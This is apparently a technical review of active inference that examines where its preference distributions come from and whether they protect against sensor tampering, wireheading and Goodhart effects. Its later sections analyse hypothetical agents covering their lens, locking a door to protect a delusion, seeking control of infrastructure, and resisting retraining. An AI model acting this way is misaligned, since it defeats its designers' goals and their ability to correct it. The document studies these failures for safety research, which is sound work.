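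Curiosity is more harmful when the agent is also learning how hidden states produce observations. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem in which the agent keeps choosing a worse action because that action leads to many distinct observations, and the agent learns something about this mapping from each one. The regret is linear as long as there are more than about twice as many possible observations as episodes.

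### Where the epistemic term comes from

If expected free energy followed from the same principle as perception, that would be a reason to accept its weight on information. Millidge and colleagues, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it does not. Variational free energy scores the belief that an agent holds after an observation, so its natural extension to the future is

E[log Q(s | o, a) − log P̃(o, s)]

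where P̃ is the generative model with the preferences built in. Expected free energy is instead

E[log Q(s | a) − log P̃(o, s)]

with the belief from before the observation. The difference between the two expressions is exactly the epistemic value. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the term comes from the way expected free energy is defined.

As a replacement, they propose the free energy of the expected future, the divergence between the predicted and the preferred joint distributions of observations and states. It contains an information-gain term, has a clearer origin, and is also the objective that Kuhn derived for POMDPs. Under exact inference, however, it depends only on how well the predicted observations match C, so it gives the agent no reason to seek information for its own sake. Replacing the cue in the T-maze with a coin toss that displays "left" or "right" at random would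 leave the predicted observations unchanged, so the visit would score the same. G, by contrast, scores the real cue 0.69 nats better than the coin toss.

How the preferences enter P̃ is a separate choice. The usual construction multiplies C(o) by the agent's own posterior. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) calls this "a convention rather than a consequence of the framework". Putting the preferences into the observation probabilities instead removes the information gain, as the comparison with control as inference showed.

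The same paper describes models in which the dispute makes no difference to behaviour. In a linear model with Gaussian noise of constant variance, every plan yields the same amount of information, so the epistemic value is constant. Suppose a robot's uncertainty about its position and its sensor noise both have variance 1. A reading then gives 0.35 nats of information wherever the robot goes. If the noise variance falls to 0.25 near a lamp, a reading there gives 0.80 nats, and the robot has a reason to go there.

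De Vries and colleagues (2025) try to restore the link to variational inference in *Expected Free Energy-Based Planning as Variational Inference*. Cooper and Velasquez describe the paper as recasting planning with G as variational inference with entropy corrections. These corrections are added to the ordinary variational objective, like the "epistemic priors" in the message-passing work mentioned earlier. Such a derivation shows that inference methods can compute G, which is useful in practice, but it does not show that an agent that infers well must value information at one nat per nat, since a different correction would give a different weight.

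Wei mentions another route, which derives expected free energy from the physics of the free energy principle. This derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have matching entropy. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments meet that condition.

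## Where the preference distribution comes from

The pragmatic value in expected free energy depends on the preference distribution C, which the mathematics takes as given. Natural selection may have supplied C in animals. For an artificial agent, a designer can write C by hand, or the agent can learn it from its own experience or from an expert.

### The dark room

An agent that only minimised surprise would seem to need no goal. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss a puzzle that critics had raised about such agents. A dark, unchanging room offers almost no surprises, yet animals do not look for one and stay there. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its prediction errors.

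Suppose the cleaning robot can shut itself in a cupboard, where its camera always gives a black picture. If the robot learns its predictions from experience, the probability it assigns to a black picture approaches 1, and its surprise approaches 0. In a corridor where four pictures appear at random with equal probability, its surprise averages at least 1.39 nats, however much it learns. A robot that minimises surprise should therefore stay in the cupboard.

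Friston replies that a dark room is surprising because "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". In the example, the designer could fix the probability of a black picture at 0.01. The surprise in the cupboard is then 4.6 nats at every step, and the robot leaves. But 0.01 is a preference rather than a forecast, since a robot in a cupboard will certainly see black pictures. The designer chose that number, and it does not follow from the principle of minimising surprise. If the designer had chosen 0.97, the robot would stay in the cupboard under the same principle.

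Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that this reply gets the agent out of the room. They criticise predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They object that the reply is either false, because people may not predict how long they will linger in rooms, or trivially true, because some self-prediction fits any behaviour. For example, it would explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing their own behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement", used this way, explained nothing.

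Hunger does not solve the dark-room problem, because it is easy to predict in a dark room. Sun and Firestone also point out that an agent that predicts it will drink, and finds that it isn't drinking, can remove the error either by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Making the prediction unrevisable would rule out the second option, but people do revise such predictions when they fast or go on hunger strike.

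In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that organisms have optimistic predictions, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar that persists through a famine. An agent that is confident enough in a prediction acts to make it come true instead of revising it. This confidence can be innate or come from habit or other people. A hunger striker is temporarily more confident in a political conviction than in the expectation of being fed. They add that ordinary explanations are circular too, since saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains little.

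Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that what counts as optimistic depends on what the agent desires. Most people would find it optimistic to predict a feast with friends, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. They also imagine the dark room with a drip feed and a thermostat. An agent whose priors cover only the state of its body should be content to stay there. Explaining why people would still want to leave requires adding priors about things like friends and hikes, which turns the list of priors into a list of desires.

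Their other example is a person who predicts that he will drink too much tonight and asks his friends to stop him. If predictions made themselves come true, this one would make him drink more. The example is a serious difficulty for a theory with only one kind of prediction, but an agent with separate forecast and preference distributions can expect to drink and prefer not to. Such an agent, however, has something very like a belief and a desire, which predictive processing was supposed to replace. Klein, who also joined the exchange, adds that a theory can fit the behaviour and still be wrong about how motivation works.

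Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead argue in *Curious Inferences* that the agent leaves the room out of curiosity. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long horizon values information, so it goes out to learn about the world. They write that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, which three of the four had disputed earlier that year in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* The robot also stops being curious once it knows everything about its building, and then only C can keep it out of the cupboard.

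### Preferences written by hand

Torresan and colleagues tested four ways of writing C for the same task. Their agents start in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and have to reach the bottom right corner. The agents can see which square they are on but have to learn what each of the four movements does. Each episode has five steps, which allows four moves, so an agent compares 256 action sequences, six of which end at the goal. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

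The four versions of C were the hard and soft preferences described earlier, each with and without goal shaping. Without goal shaping, C is the same at every step.

With goal shaping, agents with soft preferences still failed occasionally after the main learning phase ended at about episode 17, but agents with hard preferences did not. Without shaping, the success rate fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60 per cent of agents reached the goal in most later episodes. Over the whole experiment, agents without shaping spent 15 per cent of their time at the goal with soft preferences and 14.2 per cent with hard ones. The maximum is 20 per cent, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of the five steps.

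Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to the way that risk treats ignorance. Suppose C gives 0.92 to one square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A forecast that the agent will certainly be on one of those eight has a divergence of 4.6 nats from C. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over all nine squares has a divergence of only 1.9. Adding up four steps gives these scores, where lower is better:

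| Plan | Risk without goal shaping | Risk with goal shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route through the intermediate goals | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Familiar route, equally short, that misses them | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Unfamiliar plan that could end anywhere | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Without shaping, a familiar route to the goal scores worse than a plan whose results the agent cannot predict, because the agent knows it will spend three steps on the wrong squares. The agents still reached the goal most of the time, partly because they add up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same move. Torresan and colleagues suggest using soft preferences to limit the problem, but an advantage of 0.8 percentage points is weak support.

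A drawback of goal shaping is that the shaped agents learned less about how movement works, while the unshaped ones eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues think the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but did not test this.

Goal shaping, like reward shaping, can make an agent pursue the hints instead of the goal. One form of reward shaping reduces this danger by giving each square a score Φ(s) that rises towards the goal, and adding the change in Φ to the agent's reward at each move. Without discounting, these bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so every route to the goal gets the same total bonus. Goal shaping lacks this property, and in the table two equally short routes differ by 13.6 nats under it.

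The designer may also choose bad intermediate goals. Suppose she wants to suggest a first move, and makes the top middle square the goal for all three intermediate steps. An agent that goes there and pushes against the wall until time runs out misses only the final goal, so its risk is 4.9. An agent that continues to the corner misses two intermediate goals, and its risk is 9.4. Staying at the wall is therefore the better plan by this measure. A reward function that gave equal reward for each of the four goals would have the same effect. More experience would not help, because the agent learns how movement works but never revises C. The designer can, however, inspect the numbers she wrote and correct them.

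### Preferences learned from experience

Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference avoids the problem of badly specified rewards, because prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the reward function and the agent can learn these beliefs itself. They treat reward as just another observation. In FrozenLake, their agent observes its position and a score, which is positive, negative or neutral. Its prior beliefs determine whether it prefers a positive score.

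Sajid and colleagues also tested an agent that had equal preferences for all outcomes. It averaged 50 points out of 100, because it was as likely to end up in the hole as at the frisbee. This is sensible for an agent that seeks only information, since finding either one reveals where the other is. Its average was still 50 when the frisbee and the hole sometimes swapped places. They acknowledge that once such an agent knows the lake, its behaviour gradually loses its purpose.

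Treating reward as an observation does not make the designer's task easier, because she still has to choose how strongly the agent prefers each score. If the game awards a positive score for the wrong thing, an agent that prefers positive scores will pursue it.

An agent that learns its own preferences avoids this choice. In the version that Sajid and colleagues tested, the agent starts with a count of 1 for each outcome, raises the count of whatever it observes, and uses the counts, scaled to add up to one, as C. Agents came to prefer whichever outcome they had repeatedly experienced, whether that was falling into the hole or getting the frisbee. An agent that also had to learn about the lake explored at first, but after five episodes it had come to prefer the hole and went straight to it.

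If each fall adds 1 to the count, five falls give the hole a preference of 0.75, compared with 0.125 for the frisbee. The log-reward map turns these preferences into a reward function that nobody chose, in which the reward for the hole is 1.79 nats higher than for the frisbee.

Early accidents can have lasting effects. Suppose an agent can reach either the hole or the frisbee whenever it likes. If it always goes for the one with the higher count, its first visit decides its goal for good. If it chooses in proportion to the counts, its visits follow a Pólya urn process. When both counts start at one, the share of visits that go to the hole eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

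Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seeking agent as a success because they judge an agent by whether it behaves consistently over time. They concede that "ulterior motives" are undesirable if the aim is to solve a problem specified in advance. Leaving the goal unspecified avoids misspecifying it, but does not help a designer who wants the agent to seek the frisbee.

The cleaning robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 each for clean and dirty rooms, and its brush is broken for the first week, so it sees 50 dirty rooms and 10 clean ones. Its preference for a dirty room is now 0.82. After a technician repairs the brush, the robot has a reason not to use it. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a similar process in people, who often infer their values from what they do. In their example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds out that she isn't,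 and her goal becomes an ordinary belief that she revises. Giving up an unattainable goal may be healthy for a person, but in the robot this process means that a repairable fault can change what it is trying to do.

The designer could protect the goal by starting with counts of 1,000 for clean rooms and 10 for dirty ones. After the bad week, the counts are 1,010 and 60, and the robot still prefers clean rooms by 2.8 nats. But the designer has then written the preferences by hand, and the better the starting counts protect the goal, the less the robot learns from experience.

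### Preferences learned from experts

The designer has more control over which experiences determine the agent's preferences if the agent learns from an expert. Shin and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert behaviour. The network estimates C(o′ | o), the probability that the expert observes o′ immediately after o. The reward for each step is log C(o′ | o) plus an epistemic term, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total.

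Shin and colleagues compared the learned preference with a fixed preference for the goal on two standard control problems. On the mountain car problem, agents with the fixed preference learned little, which Shin and colleagues attribute to the car having to move away from the goal first. On the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, the fixed preference only slowed learning. Leaving out the epistemic term made no significant difference, so the agent was in effect maximising a learned reward.

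Shin and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning. Under the log-reward map, estimating C from what the expert observes amounts to estimating a reward function, up to scale and a constant. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, uses the same exponential relation. When actions have predictable results, it assumes that the expert follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and fits the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. In the experiments, Shin and colleagues' method did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on both problems. Compared with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, it did about as well on the mountain car and worse on the pole.

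The constant needs some care, because C(o′ | o) adds up to one separately for each current observation:

log C(o′ | o) = βR(o′) − log Z(o)

Here log Z(o) varies from place to place. Suppose an expert driver is equally likely to take either road at a fork. The learned reward for each road is log 0.5, or −0.69, while the reward on a stretch with no choices is 0. An agent that adds up these rewards may take a detour to avoid forks, although the expert did not dislike them.

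The network learns the expert's methods as well as the expert's goal. It assigns a high preference to backing away from the hill because the expert did so. If the car later got an engine that could climb the hill directly, the learned preference would still favour backing away, whereas a reward for reaching the top would not.

Shin and colleagues took their experts from a public collection of trained programs and did not test a faulty one. An agent that maximises log C corrects an expert's occasional mistakes but always repeats frequent ones. Suppose the expert meant to take the left-hand road at a fork but took the right-hand one by mistake in 30 of 100 demonstrations. Log C is then 0.85 nats higher for the left-hand road, so the agent always takes it if nothing else distinguishes the roads. If the expert had made the mistake 60 times, the agent would always take the right-hand road.

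Shin and colleagues also claim that their method solves the ill-posedness of inverse reinforcement learning, in which many different rewards fit the same behaviour. The method gives a single answer only because it defines the reward as the logarithm of how often the expert did something. It cannot distinguish the expert's mistakes from the expert's preferences, because behaviour alone does not show which is which. A designer who notices a mistake has to find better demonstrations, whereas in a handwritten C she could correct a single number.

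## Preferring observations instead of states of the world

Whoever supplies the preference distribution C also has to decide what it ranges over. The designer of the cleaning robot wants a clean room. She can define C over camera images, so that the robot prefers images that look clean, or over the states in the robot's model, so that it prefers states where the room is clean. She cannot define C over the room itself, because the robot has access to the room only through its camera and its model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, and the observed reward, which the agent receives.

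These goals come apart if the robot can tape a photograph of a clean room over its lens. The result then depends on whether its model has a separate variable for the lens:

| Goal | Robot cleans the room | Robot covers the lens, cover in the model | Robot covers the lens, cover not in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-looking picture | Met | Met | Met |
| Clean room in the robot's model | Met | Not met | Met |
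| Clean room in the world | Met | Not met | Not met |

### Which preferences a noisy camera allows

Even a robot that cannot touch its lens has to relate preferences over pictures to preferences over rooms. Suppose its camera gives the right picture 90 per cent of the time, and the designer gives a clean room a preferred probability of p. If the rooms she wants produce pictures in the usual way, the preferred probability of a clean-looking picture is

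C(clean-looking) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

As p goes from 0 to 1, the probability of a clean-looking picture goes from 0.1 to 0.9. A preference of 0.99 for clean-looking pictures would need p to be about 1.11, which is impossible for a probability, so it fails just as a preference of 0.9 did with the earlier 80 per cent camera. Champion and colleagues point out that rescaling does not help, because the equation has only one solution.

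In general, the preferences over observations have to satisfy

C(o) = Σ P(o | s) C(s)

so C(o) must be a mixture of the observation distributions that the model assigns to the different states. The more accurate the camera, the wider the range of mixtures, and a camera that is always right allows any C(o). When there are more kinds of picture than states, even mild preferences can fall outside the range. Suppose the camera gives a blurred picture 10 per cent of the time whatever the room is like. Every permitted C then assigns blurred pictures exactly 0.1, so the designer cannot express a dislike of blur.

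Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences that an agent learns by counting its observations satisfy this constraint. If the model describes the camera correctly, they satisfy it in the long run, because the frequencies of the pictures approach a mixture of this kind, but they may not satisfy it early on. For example, a robot that starts with a count of 1 for each type of picture and then sees 20 clean-looking pictures in a row has a preference of 0.95 for clean-looking pictures, which is too high for a camera that is 90 per cent accurate.

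The constraint matters for the formulas because researchers use four versions of expected free energy interchangeably. Three have already appeared, and the fourth is the "expected energy", −E[log P(o | s) + log C(s)], minus the entropy of the predicted states.

| Formula | Preferences it needs | Usable with C(clean-looking) = 0.99 and a 90% camera |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | C(o) | Yes |
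| Minus information gain, minus pragmatic value | C(o) | Yes |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | C(s) | No |
| Expected energy minus entropy | C(s) | No |

The two formulas that use C(o) are equal for any C(o), and the two that use C(s) are equal to each other. The upper bound that links the two pairs applies only when both describe the same preferences. When C(o) gives an observation a preference of 0.99, no valid C(s) matches it, so the bound does not apply.

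A designer can therefore restrict C(o) and keep all four formulas, or choose C(o) freely and give up the link to states. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in this respect because any C(s) is valid. They also report that only the state version has a derivation, which assumes that the agent reaches its preferred states. The observation version is still justified by its intuitive appeal. They stress that simple implementations plan well with either kind of preference, as long as nobody assumes that the two are interchangeable.

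All four formulas agree if every state produces a different picture. A robot that can cover its lens does not meet this condition, even if its camera is otherwise perfect, because a clean room and a covered lens give the same picture.

### Covering the lens

Suppose the uncovered camera is always right and the robot knows that the room is dirty. The stain is stubborn, so scrubbing works with probability 0.8. Covering the lens always gives a clean-looking picture and leaves the room dirty. The expected free energies for the next step, in nats, are:

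| What the designer prefers | G for scrubbing | G for covering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-looking picture, 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Clean-looking picture, 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Clean room, 0.99 | 0.43 | 4.61 |
| Clean room, 0.7 | 0.03 | 1.20 |

With a preference of 0.99 for clean-looking pictures, the robot covers the lens. Covering has a pragmatic value 0.92 nats higher than scrubbing, because scrubbing carries a 20 per cent chance of a picture that does not look clean. Scrubbing leaves the robot uncertain whether the stain is gone, so seeing the picture afterwards provides 0.50 nats of information, which is not enough to change the choice. With a preference of 0.7, the advantage of covering in pragmatic value shrinks to 0.17 nats, which is less than the 0.50 nats of information, so the robot scrubs.

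The robot switches to covering its lens when the preference for a clean-looking picture exceeds about 0.92. This corresponds to a β of 2.5 if the reward is 1 for a clean-looking picture and 0 for a dirty-looking one. An agent that maximises this reward covers the lens at any β. Epistemic value gives some protection against sensor tampering, but only while preferences are weak. The theorems on reward maximisation concern the limit of infinite β, in which the active inference robot also covers its lens.

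A less reliable camera gives the robot less reason to leave the lens uncovered. If the uncovered camera is right only 90 per cent of the time, the picture after scrubbing provides 0.25 nats of information, and the robot covers the lens once its preference for clean-looking pictures exceeds 0.72.

The protection is also indirect. The robot gets the 0.50 nats because scrubbing has an uncertain result, not because it values an uncovered lens. If the brush breaks and the robot can only wait or cover the lens, it learns nothing by waiting, because it already knows the room is dirty. It then covers the lens at any preference above 0.5.

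A second source of information removes this protection. Suppose the robot also has a floor sensor that always detects the stain, and the designer has no preference about its readings. Suppose too that the robot can scrub and cover the lens in the same step. With a preference of 0.7 for clean-looking pictures, scrubbing alone scores 0.72 and scrubbing with the lens covered scores 0.55. Covering the lens no longer loses any information, so the robot does it at every preference above 0.5. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that a reinforcement learning agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it needs them for decisions, but not if the reward comes from a separate channel. Active inference agents that receive the environment's reward as one observation among several have such a channel.

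Meeting the likelihood constraint does not prevent tampering either. Suppose the designer wants a clean room with probability 0.99 and uses the 90 per cent camera to convert this into a preference of 0.892 for clean-looking pictures. If the robot plans with preferences over pictures, covering the lens scores 0.11 and scrubbing scores 0.42, where lower is better, so it covers the lens. If it plans with the original preference over rooms, covering scores 4.61 and scrubbing 0.75, so it scrubs. Champion and colleagues ask whether minimising the state version of G leads to different behaviour from minimising the observation version. In this case it does, even though the preferences are compatible.

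The constraint also means that a strong preference for clean-looking pictures can imply a strong preference for states in which the lens is covered. A covered lens gives a clean-looking picture every time, so once the model includes the cover, C(clean-looking) = 0.99 becomes possible with a 90 per cent camera. An uncovered lens gives a clean-looking picture at most 90 per cent of the time, so C(s) has to assign at least 0.9 to covered-lens states for the average to reach 0.99.

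### Delusion boxes

Researchers who study idealised learning agents described this problem before active inference researchers adopted expected free energy. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give an agent a "delusion box", a program that sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can turn any observation into any other. The agent writes this program as part of each action. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

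Ring and Orseau compare four agents that value different things. The reinforcement learning agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. They calculate that it will do this once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not earlier, where r is the average reward it could earn without the box. If r is 0.8, the threshold is 0.83. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations uses the box to display the goal, and an agent that values correct predictions uses it to produce a predictable sequence, much like the surprise minimiser in the dark room. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, since it cannot learn about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and for the knowledge seeker they claim only that the optimal version will not consistently use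 the box.

An agent that minimises expected free energy combines the goal seeker's preferences with the knowledge seeker's curiosity, so its choice in the camera example depends on the sharpness of C. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the knowledge seeker's restraint may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations, because the knowledge seeker values whatever it could not predict. The agent that minimises expected free energy is better suited to the problem in this respect, because observations it recognises as pure noise have no epistemic value for it. However, a random draw still counts as information if the agent's model represents it as a hidden state, like the ticket in the 70/30 machine.

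Covering the lens may also give the agent new goals. Suppose a caretaker removes the photograph with probability 0.1 at each step, and the robot then sees the dirty room. With a preference of 0.99 for clean-looking pictures, this raises G from 0.01 to 0.14 per step, so the robot has a reason to lock the door. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that an agent might need control over all existing infrastructure to keep such an arrangement stable. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it receives the maximum reward for as long as it survives.

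Researchers often call such behaviour "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term for tampering with the observation channel and treats it as a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits unintended loopholes in its reward. But Everitt and colleagues use it for an agent that changes the program that computes its reward. In their definition, an agent tampers with the inputs to its reward function if it changes how its observations relate to the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. The definition has to mention the task because a camera with a photograph placed in front of it still records the photograph accurately.

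In one example, an agent in a small grid earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can visit a particular square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to its lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

They describe a simple remedy that works in principle, basing the reward on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. Such a reward can penalise the robot for taping anything to its lens, however clean the pictures look afterwards. An active inference designer could do the same by including the last action in the observation and giving "cover the lens" a very low preference. This works for tricks the designer has thought of. Everitt and colleagues prove that some history-based reward avoids the problem whenever a deterministic policy can reliably do the task, but the reward in their proof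 is given only for following that policy, which a designer who already knew it could program directly.

### What the model has to represent

In the camera example, a robot that prefers a clean room will scrub it, because it knows that covering the lens leaves the room dirty. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed this kind of goal as a general answer to the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and its utility then depends on the states in the model. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting happily in the kitchen, and he wants that belief to be accurate because he cares about the dogs and not about how things look to him.

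Hibbard gives an example in which three hidden binary variables cycle through seven configurations, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one variable takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables, earns utility by guessing the third, and can overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that it will not overwrite its observations, because errors in the cycle would then make its guesses go out of date. The result depends on this randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look, and Hibbard acknowledges that it then places no extra value on observing, which leaves it indifferent to whether it deludes itself.

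The cleaning robot's preference for a clean room keeps it from covering its lens only if its model represents the cover correctly. Suppose the model has no variable for the lens and treats every picture as a picture of the room. After a few trials in which a clean-looking picture always follows covering the lens, the model predicts that covering the lens cleans the room. Covering then scores 0.01 and scrubbing 0.43, the same scores as with a preference of 0.99 for clean-looking pictures.

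The robot might discover its mistake by taking the photograph down. Without a lens variable, its model can only account for the new pictures if the room becomes dirty again at that moment. Adding the variable allows a simpler explanation, that the room was dirty all along. Hibbard's agent learns about its box in the same way. When it stops overwriting its observations, the cycle usually continues as if it had never been interrupted, so something behind the observations must have kept going. His agent has a training period for such experiments before its real goal takes effect. A robot that already prefers a clean room, and believes it has one, has little reason to take the photograph down.

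Uncertainty about what the reward depends on can even encourage tampering. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* considers a Bayesian agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on what happens in the world or only on the pixels of a certain camera. This agent benefits from taking over the camera to find out which is true. The epistemic term in active inference would add to this incentive. The paper proposes that the agent judge each plan by the least favourable hypothesis it takes seriously. The agent then values taking over the camera no more highly than it would if its reward depended only on the world.

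*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the objection about wrong models by pointing out that they cause much simpler failures. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That does not make a missing lens variable less serious, because most errors in a model eventually produce surprising observations, but an agent that covers its lens sees exactly what its mistaken model predicts for as long as the cover stays on.

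Everitt and colleagues reach similar conclusions about rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, an idea they credit to Hibbard. The reward function must be able to read those beliefs. Suppose a model stores its belief about the room as two numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means the room is probably clean. If further training reverses the order of the numbers, an unchanged reward function will reward dirty rooms. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the training. It has no such incentive if it plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through those actions. Observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time, because a belief cannot contain more information than the history it is based on.

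The designer of a small active inference model labels the states herself, so she can read the agent's beliefs. In deep active inference, a neural network learns the states. Champion and colleagues warn that these learned states may be too entangled to interpret, which makes preferences over them hard to specify. In many cases they consider preferences over observations more practical, since the designer can write them before the agent has a full model. Hibbard wants the designer to describe the relevant part of the world in advance, such as a named person whose health matters, and have the agent find whatever matches the description in its learned model. He acknowledges that the search may find nothing. It may also find the wrong thing, such as a variable that tracks how clean the pictures look.

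In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) suggests leaving the goal uncertain. His agent learns an initially unknown utility function, and the designer specifies only what counts as evidence about it. The cleaning robot might treat the owner's complaints as evidence that a room is dirty. This makes the goal less dependent on one sensor, but the designer still has to specify the link between complaints and dirt correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn this link from data within its model, because it never observes the true rewards. They add that a link based on how a rational user behaves does not describe messages the agent has tampered with.

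### Wishful perception

Preferences can also distort an agent's beliefs without any tampering. If the robot uses its preference of 0.99 for a clean room as its prior in perception, a dirty-looking picture from the 90 per cent camera gives

P(clean | dirty-looking) = (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.92

With an even prior, the answer would be 0.10. The robot looks at a dirty room, concludes that it is probably clean and puts the brush away.

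The usual reply is that active inference uses C, the preferences over observations, only to score plans and not for perception. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* presents this separation as a strength of the framework, since the posterior over hidden states represents the agent's beliefs and C represents its desires.

Champion and colleagues show how an older derivation could mix the two. It factors the joint distribution of states and observations into P(s | o)P(o) and then reads P(o) as the agent's preferences, while P(s | o) remains the ordinary posterior. Suppose that the wanted states produce observations in the usual way and that the posterior is the same with and without the preferences. Bayes' rule then gives

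P(o | s)P(s) / P(o) = P(o | s)C(s) / C(o)

Cancelling P(o | s) leaves P(s) proportional to C(s), and since each sums to one, they are equal. So a robot that expects a dirty room half the time would have to want a dirty room half the time. The cancellation assumes that every state can produce the observation, so it does not apply to a camera that is always right, because the picture then determines the state regardless of the prior. Champion and colleagues find the problem only in earlier publications.

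The reply does not cover agents whose goals are priors inside the model, as in the mountain car example. Such an agent has to apply the goal only to future states and keep it from influencing its belief about the present. Conditioning on success creates the same difficulty when the state is hidden. Suppose the robot thinks its battery is equally likely to be full or nearly empty, and that it will finish the job with probability 0.9 if the battery is full and 0.1 if it is nearly empty. Given that it finishes, the probability of a full battery is 0.9. If the robot plans with that figure instead of 0.5, it will not stop to recharge.

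## Whether preferred observations protect against Goodhart effects

A Goodhart effect is the loss of an intended goal through strong optimisation of a stand-in for it. Sensor tampering can cause this, as when a robot tapes a photograph over its lens and achieves the goal its designer wrote down but not the one she intended. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of students with a strong incentive to do well in exams, who may cheat, so that their marks stop tracking what they know. Below, the "true reward" measures the intended goal, and the "proxy" is the reward the agent actually gets.

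Sajid and colleagues claimed that preferences avoid the problem of badly specified rewards. The opposing argument is that they only rename it:

1. Under the log-reward map, a log preference is a reward, up to scale and a constant.
2. An agent that strongly optimises a wrong reward tends to depart from the intended goal.
3. An active inference agent strongly optimises its log preferences.
4. Therefore an active inference agent with a wrong preference distribution also tends to depart from the intended goal.

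The first premise follows from algebra, and the second needs evidence. A defender of active inference could object to the third, because expected free energy contains terms besides log preferences, and these might restrain the agent's pursuit of preferred observations.

### How a wrong reward goes wrong

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), studies when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone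 earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worse for the owner, so this pair is hackable.

The first proxy is safe only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, an even chance of cleaning the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen for certain, but is worth half as much to the owner as the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in a finite MDP, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Pragmatic value is also linear in these frequencies, so the theorem covers preference distributions too.

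The result still holds if we consider only policies that do well by the proxy. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This applies to an active inference agent that scores a finite list of action sequences, and equally to a reward maximiser that compares the same list. In either case, the designer can't learn from the theorem which proxy is safe.

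Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often it does in grids, a grid with a cliff, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs. For each environment they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, varying either the weight of a policy-entropy bonus or the temperature of the action probabilities. The true return first rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. Because the rewards were random and the environments small, this figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward would fail, but the experiments show that the effect can occur without special construction.

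Their measure of optimisation pressure corresponds closely to the precision, β, because the weight of the entropy bonus is the temperature from control as inference, 1/β. Raising the precision is therefore one way to optimise harder.

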